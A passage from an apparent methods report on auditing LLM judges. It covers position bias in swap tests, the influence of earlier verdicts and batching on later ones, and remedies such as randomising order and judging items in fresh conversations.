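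None of this is visible in the benchmark's final ratings. When the researchers converted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into ratings of whole models, the five criteria explained almost 100% of the variation in the overall rating. Combining hundreds of verdicts averages out the unexplained part of each one, so a leaderboard can closely match the rubric even when the rubric barely explains the individual verdicts.

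## Swapping the order of the answers being compared

Rerunning an identical request shows how much a judge's verdict varies by chance. A swap test changes only the order of the answers. The auditor asks the judge to compare answers A and B, then asks again in a fresh conversation with B first. The order doesn't affect which answer is better, so if the two verdicts conflict, at least one is wrong. A judge that picks A both times has kept its verdict despite the swap, but one that picks whichever answer comes first both times has chosen by position. Researchers call this position bias, and distinguish primacy (favouring the first slot) from recency (favouring the last). A tie in only one of the two orders also counts as a change of verdict.

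### Measuring stability, consistency and direction

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposed three measures for swap tests. The final version, published in December 2025, covers 15 judges and 22 tasks, with more than 150,000 evaluations of answers from about 40 models. Eight of the tasks came from MT-Bench and 14 from DevBench, a test of software development. The judges included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all much less capable than the models of December 2026.

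Repetition stability is the average share of verdicts that match the most common one when a judge sees the same request several times. If the judge sees request $j$ a total of $n_j$ times and gives verdict $k$ on $c_{jk}$ of them, then over $N$ requests

$$RS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\max_k c_{jk}}{n_j}.$$

The researchers ran each request three times at temperature 1. With three runs, a judge that chose between two answers at random would score 0.75 on average, so a score near 0.75 is poor.

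Position consistency is the share of the $n$ pairs on which the verdict survives the swap:

$$PC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{same winner, or a tie, in both orders}].$$

Preference fairness shows which slot benefits when the verdict doesn't survive. Let $f$ be the share of all pairs on which the conflicting verdicts lean towards the first slot, and $s$ the share on which they lean towards the second. Shi and colleagues weight each share by its proportion of the inconsistent pairs and rescale the result to run from −1 (always first) to 1 (always second). The weights turn out to cancel:

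$$PF = s\cdot\frac{s}{s+f} - f\cdot\frac{f}{s+f} = \frac{s^2-f^2}{s+f} = s - f.$$

| Judge | MT-Bench: RS | PC | PF | DevBench: RS | PC | PF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

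When the answers were swapped, GPT-4 changed its verdict about equally often on MT-Bench and DevBench. On MT-Bench the changes favoured each position about equally, while on DevBench nearly all of them favoured the first. Reporting only consistency would hide this difference, and reporting only fairness could make GPT-4 seem unaffected by order on MT-Bench.

### Why close answers cause more trouble

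Position consistency depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers. Shi and colleagues measured the gap as the distance of a model's win rate from one half, where

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{n}\left[C_w + \tfrac{1}{2}(C_t + C_I)\right].$$

Here $C_w$ counts the pairs that the model won in both orders, $C_t$ the ties in both orders and $C_I$ the inconsistent pairs. Consistency rose with the gap for every judge. The length of the question, answers and prompt made little difference.

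Part of this relationship is arithmetic. An inconsistent pair counts as half a win for each side, which pulls the win rate towards one half. If 40% of pairs are inconsistent, a model that wins all the others has a win rate of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the gap is only 0.3. The gap can never exceed half the position consistency, so a large gap is possible only if the judge is fairly consistent.

Other evidence avoids this circularity. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that measured the gap with scores instead of win rates and also found fewer conflicting verdicts when the answers' scores were further apart. *Reliability without Validity*, from June 2026, compared MT-Bench with JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct verdict that is often hard to work out. The median share of verdicts that changed after a swap was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. But Claude Opus 4.6 and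 Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, changed a smaller share of their verdicts there than on MT-Bench. This fits the idea that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which answer is better, since a pair may be hard for one judge and easy for another.

An auditor can't easily tell from the similarity of two texts whether a judge's choice between them will depend on their order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, after equalising the summaries' lengths. Pairs on which the judges chose by position averaged 0.876 on a standard measure of similarity, and the other pairs averaged 0.868.

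### A changed verdict is not always position bias

If a judge is close to undecided, its verdict may change after a swap for the same reason that it may change after a rerun. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the judge chooses A when A stands first, and $p_2$ the probability that it chooses A when A stands second. Suppose that it must choose one of the answers and that each request starts a fresh conversation. The two orders produce different winners with probability

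$$D_{\text{swap}} = p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1) = p_1 + p_2 - 2p_1p_2.$$

Two runs in the first order disagree with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$, and two runs in the second with probability $2p_2(1-p_2)$. The average of these is

$$D_{\text{rerun}} = p_1 + p_2 - p_1^2 - p_2^2.$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$D_{\text{swap}} - D_{\text{rerun}} = p_1^2 + p_2^2 - 2p_1p_2 = (p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

Suppose $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.6$. The judge's verdicts disagree after a swap with probability $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$, and after a rerun in the same order with probability $0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33$. The difference is 0.09, or $0.3^2$, so more than three quarters of the disagreement after a swap would have occurred without changing the order. If $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$, half of all swaps produce a different winner even though the judge has no position bias.

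The data for this calculation come from the November 2026 experiment by Zarei and colleagues, who repeated their test three times on 50 of the articles, with the summaries placed before the article and no ties allowed. The last column below is the square root of the difference, a typical size for the gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$.

| Judge | Swaps that disagree | Reruns that disagree | Difference, from the midpoint | Typical gap |
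|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45–47% | 1.6% | 44 points | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42–46% | 12.8% | 32 points | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31–33% | 4.1% | 28 points | 0.53 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 21–26% | 14.9% | 8 points | 0.29 |

Swapping the answers changes the first two judges' verdicts at almost the same rate, but the judges differ in their sensitivity to order once the changes seen in reruns are subtracted. For GPT-OSS-120b, chance accounts for nearly two thirds of the changes.

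The same reasoning supports Shi and colleagues' claim that the position bias of capable judges isn't random variation, although high repetition stability (RS) alone doesn't establish it. With three runs and two options, two runs of the same comparison disagree at a rate of $2(1 - RS)$. For GPT-4 on MT-Bench, that rate is about 6%, compared with 18% when the order of the answers is swapped. The comparison is rough because the researchers estimated stability from a sample of the pairs.

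Without reruns, an auditor can still detect an effect of order if the rate of change is very high. If order has no effect, $p_1$ and $p_2$ both equal some $p$, and the expected rate of change, $2p(1-p)$, never exceeds one half. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) used this ceiling in a test of panels of judges, where 55.4% of swaps produced a different winner, more than chance alone can explain. The rates for its Llama and Qwen judges were below 50%, so they could reflect chance, a mild position bias or both. If the judge may also declare a tie, the ceiling is two thirds. Llama 3 8B exceeded that in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), with inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs, compared with 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 44.4% for Qwen3 4B.

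The squared difference has no sign, so it doesn't show which slot a judge favours. To find this out, an auditor can present both orders equally often and measure how often the judge picks the first slot. On one question this share is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(p_1 - p_2)$. An audit should use both measures, because the share averaged over many questions can equal one half even for a judge with a strong position bias, if the judge favours the first slot on some questions and the second on others.

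### Which slot judges favour

*Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) reports 8,000 blind comparisons of dictionary definitions. The definitions came from five established English dictionaries and four language models, which also served as the judges and strongly favoured their own definitions. The judges chose the definition shown first 65.7% of the time. If the order was balanced, showing a definition first rather than second raised its chance of winning by about 31 percentage points on average.

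Padolsey's tests for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, found the opposite preference, with about 61% of choices going to the second response. The models he names include GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The same model can favour the first answer in one test and the second in another. In Yagubyan's experiment, the answer that came first won most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 273 pairs, and whichever came first on only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second both times on 794 pairs and the first on 1, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, at 68 and 38.

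The layout of the prompt may explain some of these reversals. Zarei and colleagues placed the article either before or after the two summaries. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. The summary next to the article had the advantage in seven of the eight combinations of four judges and two layouts. A published finding that a model favours the first answer may therefore not hold for another prompt, so an auditor has to test the prompt that the organisation uses.

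*Reliability without Validity* tested newer and stronger models. The table compares its swap results with an upper estimate of how often reruns disagree, calculated as twice the share of runs that differed from the majority.

| Judge | MT-Bench: swaps | Reruns, at most | JudgeBench: swaps | Reruns, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
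| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 7.0% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 11.4% | 15.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 5.0% | 38.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 1.0% | 36.7% | 2.6% |

Swapping the answers changed Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts about as often as rerunning the same prompt did, so these figures show no sign of position bias. Qwen3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 had similar swap rates on MT-Bench, but Qwen's reruns almost never disagreed, so nearly all its changes came from the order. More than half of MiniMax's changes could be chance. These comparisons assume that the swap rates are for single verdicts, not majorities. The researchers disabled or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so they might behave differently with it switched on.

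The study's main measure is the distance between the share of first-slot wins and one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. This measure is less trustworthy than the swap rates. Without ties, a distance of 0.192 would require at least 38% of verdicts to change after a swap, twice Qwen's actual rate. MT-Bench allows ties, which probably explains the mismatch. A judge that often declares a tie picks the first slot less than half the time even if it ignores order.

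### A list whose order depended on the author

Order can matter more when a judge picks from a list than when it compares a pair. Shi and colleagues had four judges pick the best of three answers, and rotated each list so that every answer appeared in each position once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency on MT-Bench was 0.67, compared with 0.82 for pairs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 0.34, compared with 0.70. Some of this drop was to be expected, because three verdicts had to agree instead of two.

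Without rotating the order of the answers, it is hard to tell whether place has any effect. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, studied judges that scored AI-written responses to workplace tasks. A worker with experience in the occupation also rated each of 4,501 responses. The judges scored responses either one at a time (pointwise) or in a list (listwise), and each list usually held five responses in a fixed order. A response's place in the list was associated with the model that wrote it, with a Cramér's V of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

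Their main comparison used a version of Qwen3.5-9B that they had trained on worker ratings. To see how much of the variation in scores goes with a grouping of the responses, such as by place, write $s_i$ for the score of response $i$ and $m_i$ for the average score in its group. The share of score variance that lies between groups is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(m_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(s_i)}.$$

| Share of score variance associated with | Workers | Pointwise judge | Listwise judge |
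|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the list | 0.8% | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| Model that wrote the response | 5.8% | 13.2% | 34.6% |

Authorship could explain part of the 5.7% share for place in the listwise scores. These scores differed far more between authors, and certain authors appeared more often in certain places, so place would be associated with the scores even if it had no effect on them. In the workers' ratings, the share for place is about 14% of the share for authorship, and in the pointwise scores it is about 7%. Applying these ratios to the listwise judge's 34.6% share for authorship gives 4.8% and 2.4%, so authorship could plausibly account for anything from two fifths to more than four fifths of the 5.7%. This range is a rough guess, because the listwise judge may have favoured different authors from the ones that workers and the pointwise judge preferred.

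Lyu and Thompson also tried to remove the influence of position by subtracting the average difference between positions from every score. Authorship's share still rose by 18.2 percentage points between the pointwise and listwise versions, compared with 21.2 points before the adjustment, so position seems to explain little of that rise. However, the adjustment assumes that a given position changes every response's score by the same amount, and it also removes any real difference in quality between responses in different positions. The researchers call such adjustments observational controls and do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

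The two versions also differed in more than the number of responses. The listwise prompt included a worked example with real ratings and asked for one rating per response, while the pointwise prompt asked the judge to fill in a 35-field survey. The rise from 0.9% to 5.7% therefore can't be attributed to the list format alone. The data show that place and score were more closely associated in the listwise version, but not that moving a response to another place would have changed its score. The parole researchers faced the same limitation. Shuffling each list independently would have made it possible to test whether place affected the scores.

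Order can also affect pointwise judging, in which the model scores each answer separately. In Padolsey's tests, the average score for clarity was about 3.5% lower when clarity was the last criterion in the rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a way to test the effect of the order of the score options by rotating them so that each score appears equally often in each position.

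### Correcting for order

Randomising the order takes no extra computation. If answer A wins with probability $p_1 = 0.9$ in one order and $p_2 = 0.6$ in the other, it wins 75% of the time on average, and position favours neither answer over many comparisons. The order still affects each verdict, so randomising turns a bias into noise. That noise may be acceptable in an average over thousands of comparisons, but it is hard to defend when a single verdict decides somebody's grade.

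Showing answers in a fixed order can distort the results. *Reliability without Validity* notes that the standard loader for RewardBench, a benchmark with known correct verdicts, puts every correct answer first. A judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score, so the researchers randomised the positions. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), every comparison in the main experiment placed a reference answer first. The paper acknowledges that a preference for either position would not average out and could shift the win rates.

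Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts takes twice as many requests, but it removes the variation that comes from choosing an order at random. In the example, the average of two verdicts has a variance of 0.083 when each order is used once, compared with 0.094 when the order is chosen at random each time. For a benchmark with plenty of questions, it may still be better to use the second request on a new question, because a steady judge that ignores order would give the same verdict twice.

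Averaging also shrinks real preferences. Suppose a judge chooses by slot half the time and otherwise chooses the better answer, A, with probability 0.8. Across both orders, it chooses A with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65$. A still leads, but by half as much. *Who Judges Matters* found this effect when it measured how far judges favour models from their own family. The estimate was roughly three times higher among pairs with consistent verdicts than among all pairs. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because selecting consistent pairs leaves out those on which the judge had only a weak preference.

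Another common rule is to call a split verdict a tie. If a tie is worth half a win, this gives the same result as averaging. In the example, A wins both comparisons with probability 0.54, B wins both with probability 0.04, and they tie with probability 0.42, so A's score is $0.54 + 0.42/2 = 0.75$. The rule makes the uncertainty visible but doesn't make the judge less sensitive to order. It can also leave few decisions. At Claude 3 Haiku's consistency of 0.23 on DevBench, more than three quarters of its verdicts would be ties. Discarding the split verdicts instead would raise A's score from 0.75 to $0.54/0.58$, or about 0.93, which exaggerates the judge's preference.

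Verdicts that stay the same after the swap seem coherent. Zarei and colleagues checked sets of three summaries for cycles, in which a judge prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Among sets where every verdict stayed the same, at most 1.7% contained a cycle. But in the worst case, only 117 of 800 sets had verdicts that all stayed the same. Coherent verdicts can also be wrong, because swapping does not affect biases about the answer itself, such as a preference for longer answers.

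Letting the judge declare a tie can make its verdicts less consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added this option to their basic prompt, the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article placed first, the share of pairs on which GPT-5-mini chose the same slot in both orders fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% it declared a tie in only one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever declared a tie, yet in the same layout its share of same-slot choices rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

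The option worked better when the judge scored four criteria separately and first wrote an analysis of each summary on its own. The combination cut inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with scoring the criteria without either change. However, the judge named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons and mostly declared ties. For informativeness, the criterion that depends most on content, the median rate of inconsistency was still 42.7%.

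A statistical model can instead estimate the effect of order and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026) builds on models of paired comparisons in which the chance of winning depends on the quality of both answers and on their order. In a simple version,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first answer wins})}{P(\text{second answer wins})} = \theta_{\text{first}} - \theta_{\text{second}} + \delta,$$

where each $\theta$ is the quality of an answer as the judge sees it and $\delta$ is the advantage of standing first. This does not require every pair in both orders, but the order has to vary. If one model's answers always come first, the data can't separate its quality from $\delta$. A single $\delta$ also assumes that order matters equally on every question, which is doubtful for judges whose favoured slot changes with the task. An auditor can relax this by estimating a separate $\delta$ for each task, at the cost of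 needing more comparisons.

Telling the judge to ignore position is the easiest remedy, but it can backfire. In one of Padolsey's tests, an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than five percentage points. The same kind of instruction had different effects with other labels, so any such instruction needs its own swap test.

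## Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

A swap test changes the order of the answers within one comparison. Cases that a judge decided earlier in the same conversation may also influence it, because a language model works from the whole conversation so far, including its own verdicts. For example, when the judge grades an eleventh essay, its input also includes the first ten essays and their grades.

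Organisations judge many items in one conversation mainly to save money, since they can then use one long set of instructions for all of them. This is the closest LLM judges come to a court's list of cases. Unlike the parole researchers, an auditor can assign the sequence, for example by giving a model the same item after ten rejections, after ten approvals or with nothing before it.

### An experiment with assigned histories

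In *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) did this with 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sid-Ali Temkit is the only author and lists a company, chut.app, as his affiliation. He posted the paper in May 2026 and revised it in June.

The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. "Yes" always meant approval. Each of these three domains had 21 test items: seven clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline. The models judged every item alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers from the same domain. The earlier answers were 90% "no" in a mostly-no history, 90% "yes" in a mostly-yes history and half of each in a mixed history. Ten repetitions of each condition produced 84,088 replies.

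Temkit measured the influence of a history with a bias score,

$$BS = P(r^* \mid \text{history}) - P(r^* \mid \text{alone}),$$

where $r^*$ is "yes" for a mostly-yes history and "no" for the other two. After a one-sided history, a positive score means that the judge moved towards the prevailing answer.

The average score was −0.054. Under the formula, a negative score means moving away from $r^*$. Temkit describes the result in the abstract as a shift of about five percentage points in the probability of "no", and elsewhere as evidence that models conform to their history, but neither description fits the formula.

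| History | Bias score | Answer it tracks | Change in "yes" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly no | −0.113 | No | +11.3 points |
| Mixed | −0.101 | No | +10.1 points |
| Mostly yes | +0.053 | Yes | +5.3 points |

Every kind of history made approval more likely, and "yes" verdicts rose by 8.9 points on average. The average of −0.054 combines changes in "no" and "yes" verdicts, so it doesn't measure the shift in either one.

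Temkit's examples confirm that the scores follow the formula. In all ten fresh conversations, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a comment calling something the dumbest idea its writer had ever heard. After ten mostly negative turns, it approved the comment all ten times, and Temkit lists the bias score as −1. In a separate test on code, without a history, the probability that a reply began with "Yes" was 0.13 for this model and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B. Both probabilities rose after mostly-no histories and after mostly-yes histories. That test is weaker evidence, because a model may also learn from earlier answers to open its reply with "Yes" or "No".

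Comparing the histories with one another also removes whatever effect they share. Judges said "yes" six points less often after a mostly-yes history than after a mostly-no one, so on average the content of the history pushed verdicts away from the majority answer in that history.

### Which items moved, and how soon

The most common verdict on an item differed from the one it received alone in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item, history and length. The share was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Temkit did not compare these figures with a second set of runs in which the items were judged alone. However, in about 88% of the combinations that he could classify, the model had given the same verdict every time it judged the item alone, so chance probably explains only a small part of the changes.

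Verdicts shifted more on items where the model's fresh verdicts were inconsistent. The average bias score was −0.135 where the fresh verdicts were most divided and −0.041 where they were unanimous. Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the absolute size of the score, but chance inflates this figure. If a judge returns "yes" half the time, the "yes" rates in two sets of ten runs will differ by about 18 percentage points on average by chance alone.

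Mostly-no histories had a stronger effect than mostly-yes ones, with average absolute scores of 0.169 and 0.111, a ratio of 1.52. Because these scores measure only the size of the effect, they don't show that rejections led to more rejections.

Longer histories had about the same effect as short ones. The fitted slope implies a change of only 0.2 points between 5 and 50 turns. Temkit tested no history shorter than five turns, so the effect may begin with the first turn. The one exception was Llama 3.2 3B, whose probability of opening with "Yes" on code rose by a further 4 points between 5 and 50 turns of mostly-no history, and by 13 points with mostly-yes history.

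Temkit also concludes that five negative turns have the same effect anywhere in a 50-turn conversation, but they may have had no effect in his test. He put them at the start, at the end or spread throughout, with the other 45 turns balanced, and two models' average scores on code were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. With 50 balanced turns and no extra negative ones, the same models scored −0.30 and −0.45 on the same items, an average of about −0.38.

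### How measurement choices changed the result

A program converted each reply into "yes" or "no". Temkit's first version had 12 patterns for "no" and 10 for "yes". The "no" patterns were broader, including any use of the word "avoid", and the program checked them first, so a hedged approval such as "fine, but avoid the sauce" could count as a rejection. When Temkit made the two sets of patterns symmetrical, 1,643 replies changed from "no" to "yes". The average effect $d$ (the mean score divided by its standard deviation) went from −0.14 to −0.17, and for forum comments from −0.07 to −0.12.

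The estimated gap between the effects of negative and positive histories also depended on the analysis. The code repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, describes an earlier version in which negative histories had 2.6 times the effect of positive ones. The later figure of 1.52 compares the two histories on the same items, whereas a ratio of overall averages also depends on which items each average includes.

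Even the revised program could not classify 7.09% of the replies. Most of these came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, and many began "This depends on". Such replies are probably more common on borderline items, where the effect is largest, so dropping them probably skews the estimate of the effect. They were also more frequent without a history (9.7%) than with one (6.3% to 7.4%).

To see how far the missing verdicts could change the result, Temkit filled them all in against the effect, and then all in its favour. This gave $d$ = −0.03 in one case and −0.32 in the other. Under the bias-score formula, his descriptions of the two cases are swapped, apparently through the same confusion over signs, but the range is unaffected. Both extremes are unlikely, since they require every unreadable reply to lean the same way. Still, with 7% of replies missing, the size of a small effect is quite uncertain.

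The 8,387 bias scores came from only 63 test items, and scores on the same item tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation for items was 0.066, with about 133 scores per item, so the same correction as for correlated judges gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{8387}{1 + 132 \times 0.066} \approx 860$$

independent scores. Temkit's headline $p$-value, below $10^{-53}$, ignores this. When he resampled whole items instead, the 95% interval for $d$ ran from −0.21 to −0.13, about twice as wide as it would be for independent scores. The interval for forum comments included zero.

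### How often other items change a verdict

Other researchers have found that verdicts depend on what else the judge sees. Xie and Alanwar ran the best-controlled of these tests in *Judged in Company* (2026), where a model received 25 items in one prompt and returned all 25 verdicts together. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated the harm in social media comments, graded short science answers and predicted the star ratings of reviews. Each task had 2,000 items, which the researchers randomly divided into batches several times.

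For harm and grading, moving an item to a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels changed at most 8.4%, and repeating the same prompts under different computing conditions changed at most 2.1%. In four larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, a new batch changed 6% to 15%. Star ratings were easier, and a new batch changed only 3% to 4% of decisions about whether a review was favourable.

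Comparing scores with human labels barely revealed the problem. The scores separated the labelled classes about as well in batches as alone, with a difference of at most 0.033 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To see why, suppose that each item has a hidden score and passes if the score exceeds a threshold. Let $D$ be the share of the variance in hidden scores that comes from the batch. If scores follow a bell curve and half the items pass, two random batches give an item different verdicts with probability

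$$\frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}.$$

This is 4.5% when $D$ is 1% and 14.4% when $D$ is 10%. Small disturbances affect many verdicts because many items lie close to the threshold. As with a model upgrade, overall accuracy can stay the same if as many errors are corrected as introduced.

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) found something similar when models decided which articles to include in five literature reviews. Judging 20 articles together instead of one at a time changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. In one review, Llama's main performance score rose from 0.37 to 0.46 although 85 decisions became wrong and only 29 became right. The score rose because it gives extra weight to finding relevant articles, and the model included more articles.

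In the test closest to ordinary marking, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*) had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 student reports separately, then one after another in a running conversation, in alphabetical order and in reverse. Grades in both sequences differed significantly from those given separately. The average grades from the two sequences agreed only moderately on the students' relative standing (intraclass correlation 0.53). Rerun noise doesn't easily explain this disagreement, because single runs without a history had agreed at 0.67 or better on a larger set of reports.

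Zhou and colleagues also suggest that separate grading was better at identifying weak reports. Of the 12 reports that teaching assistants had marked low, five (41.7%) appeared in the model's bottom fifth under separate grading, against four (33.3%) and three (25.0%) in the other two conditions. Twelve reports are too few to support the claim.

### Imitation, contrast and other explanations

A judge might imitate its earlier answers. Evidence of carry-over is strong when a judge scores several qualities of one text. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that GPT-4's scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.979 when it gave both in one reply, compared with 0.315 for human raters. But Temkit's results across separate items show the opposite effect, with fewer approvals after a mostly-yes history than after a mostly-no one.

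They fit contrast better, because every answer in Temkit's histories was correct. A series of rejections was therefore also a series of bad items, and borderline code may look good after code full of security holes. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this effect, which they call threshold priming. They asked models to rate how relevant passages were to a search query, placing the same moderately relevant passages after either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. With four passages in each part, a GPT-4 model gave the later ones an average of 1.08 out of 3 after highly relevant passages and 1.67 after irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B showed the same tendency, as human assessors had in earlier research. Llama 2 70B also showed it in the shortest batches, but showed a slight opposite tendency in the longest.

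It is hard to distinguish whether a judge is contrasting an item with the earlier items or reacting to its own earlier verdicts. A judge that had just written nine rejections might approve the tenth item because the streak seemed too long, a habit that researchers have reported in human asylum judges. To separate the two effects, Xie and Alanwar stopped a model just before it wrote a verdict and edited what came before. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, while keeping the texts, changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. Both the texts and the verdicts therefore matter, but these tests do not show whether decisions moved towards or away from the earlier verdicts.

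Judging articles in batches may also shift a model's verdicts towards a familiar mix. In the four literature reviews where fewer than a fifth of the articles belonged, Llama's inclusion rate was 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points higher when it judged 20 articles together. In the review where 53% belonged, the rate was 25.3 points lower. Hida and colleagues suggest that batches move the inclusion rate towards the middle, but they had only one balanced review.

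Temkit attributes part of his result to a general lean towards "no", but his data suggest a lean in fresh conversations instead. By his labels, a third of the code samples were clearly good, so a judge that recognised them should approve at least 33% of all samples. In fresh conversations, the two models he examined opened with "Yes" only 13% and 14% of the time, and earlier verdicts made them more lenient. This reading is tentative because outside raters agreed poorly about the code and a model can approve without starting with "Yes".

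Long conversations can also make a model's answers worse in general. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025), cited by Temkit, reports that accuracy could fall by as much as 73% on multiple-choice science questions. It did not test judging. The largest fall was for Gemini Flash, from 47.6% to 12.8%, after a long series of questions on other subjects with the instructions given only at the beginning. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form. Repeating the instructions just before the question brought accuracy back up to 43.8%.

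The length of the conversation explains less than half of the effect Temkit found. When he replaced 50 mixed verdicts on code with 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, "no" verdicts fell by 5 points instead of 30 for GPT-4.1 Nano, and by 18 instead of 45 for Llama 3.2 3B.

These experiments show that a pattern like the one in the parole study can arise without fatigue. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro gave passages far lower scores in a batch than alone, except for those at the very front of the batch. Dividing a list into smaller batches could produce a peak at the start of each one, much like the jump in favourable rulings after each break.

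### Fresh conversations and interleaving

Judging each item in a fresh conversation removes the influence of other items completely, but it does not guarantee better verdicts. Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict on each item from 15 random batches, and it differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict matched the human label in more than half of these disagreements. The main argument for judging items separately is fairness, because a student's grade should not depend on which other essays were in the prompt.

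Fresh conversations also cost less than they seem to, because providers can store instructions that many requests share and charge less for reading them again, often a tenth of the normal price or less. Suppose the instructions take 5,000 tokens and each item takes 200. If stored tokens are charged at a tenth of the normal price, the input for one item costs as much as 700 full-price tokens, leaving aside the output and the cost of storing the text.

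| Method | Cost per item |
|---|---|
| Alone, without stored instructions | 5,200 |
| Alone, with stored instructions | 700 |
| In a prompt of 25 items | 400 |
| As the 25th item in a running conversation, with stored text | 1,180 |

A running conversation costs more here than fresh ones, since every request includes all the earlier items. Temkit assumes that fresh conversations cost more because they give up this discount. The only way to save money is to put many items into one prompt, and that saves much less once the instructions are stored. The discount requires a minimum length, between 512 and 4,096 tokens for the commercial models that Xie and Alanwar checked.

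As a second-best remedy, Temkit recommends interleaving items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no". His evidence is weak. Three models judged all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, either sorted from good to bad or interleaved. The share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100% in the sorted sequence and showed no trend in the interleaved one. But the sorted sequence ended with the clearly bad items, so the share would have risen even if each verdict had been independent. The average bias score was further from zero with interleaving (−0.116) than with sorting (−0.015), and mixed histories had also shifted verdicts by ten points in the main experiment. Interleaving also requires knowing in advance which items are likely to get a "yes", which is what the judge is supposed to determine.

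Random order is easier to arrange and prevents any group of items from always following the same neighbours. But each verdict still depends on chance, and voting reduces that dependence slowly. When Xie and Alanwar judged every batch nine times, each time in a different order, and took the majority verdict, 52% to 60% of the disagreements between batches remained, partly because reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it. An organisation that still wants batches can judge a sample of items alone and in two random batches, then compare how many verdicts change with how many change in a plain rerun.

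## Answer length and authorship, which can go together with quality

A judge's preferences about the answer itself persist even in a fresh conversation. Preferences for long answers and for the judge's own writing are especially hard to assess, because length and authorship often go together with quality. A longer answer may cover more of the question, and a strong model that picks its own answer over a weaker model's may be right. If a judge chooses the longer answer 60% of the time, that could be bias, good judgement or some of each. To find out, an auditor has to vary length or authorship while holding quality fixed.

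### Adjusting for length by regression
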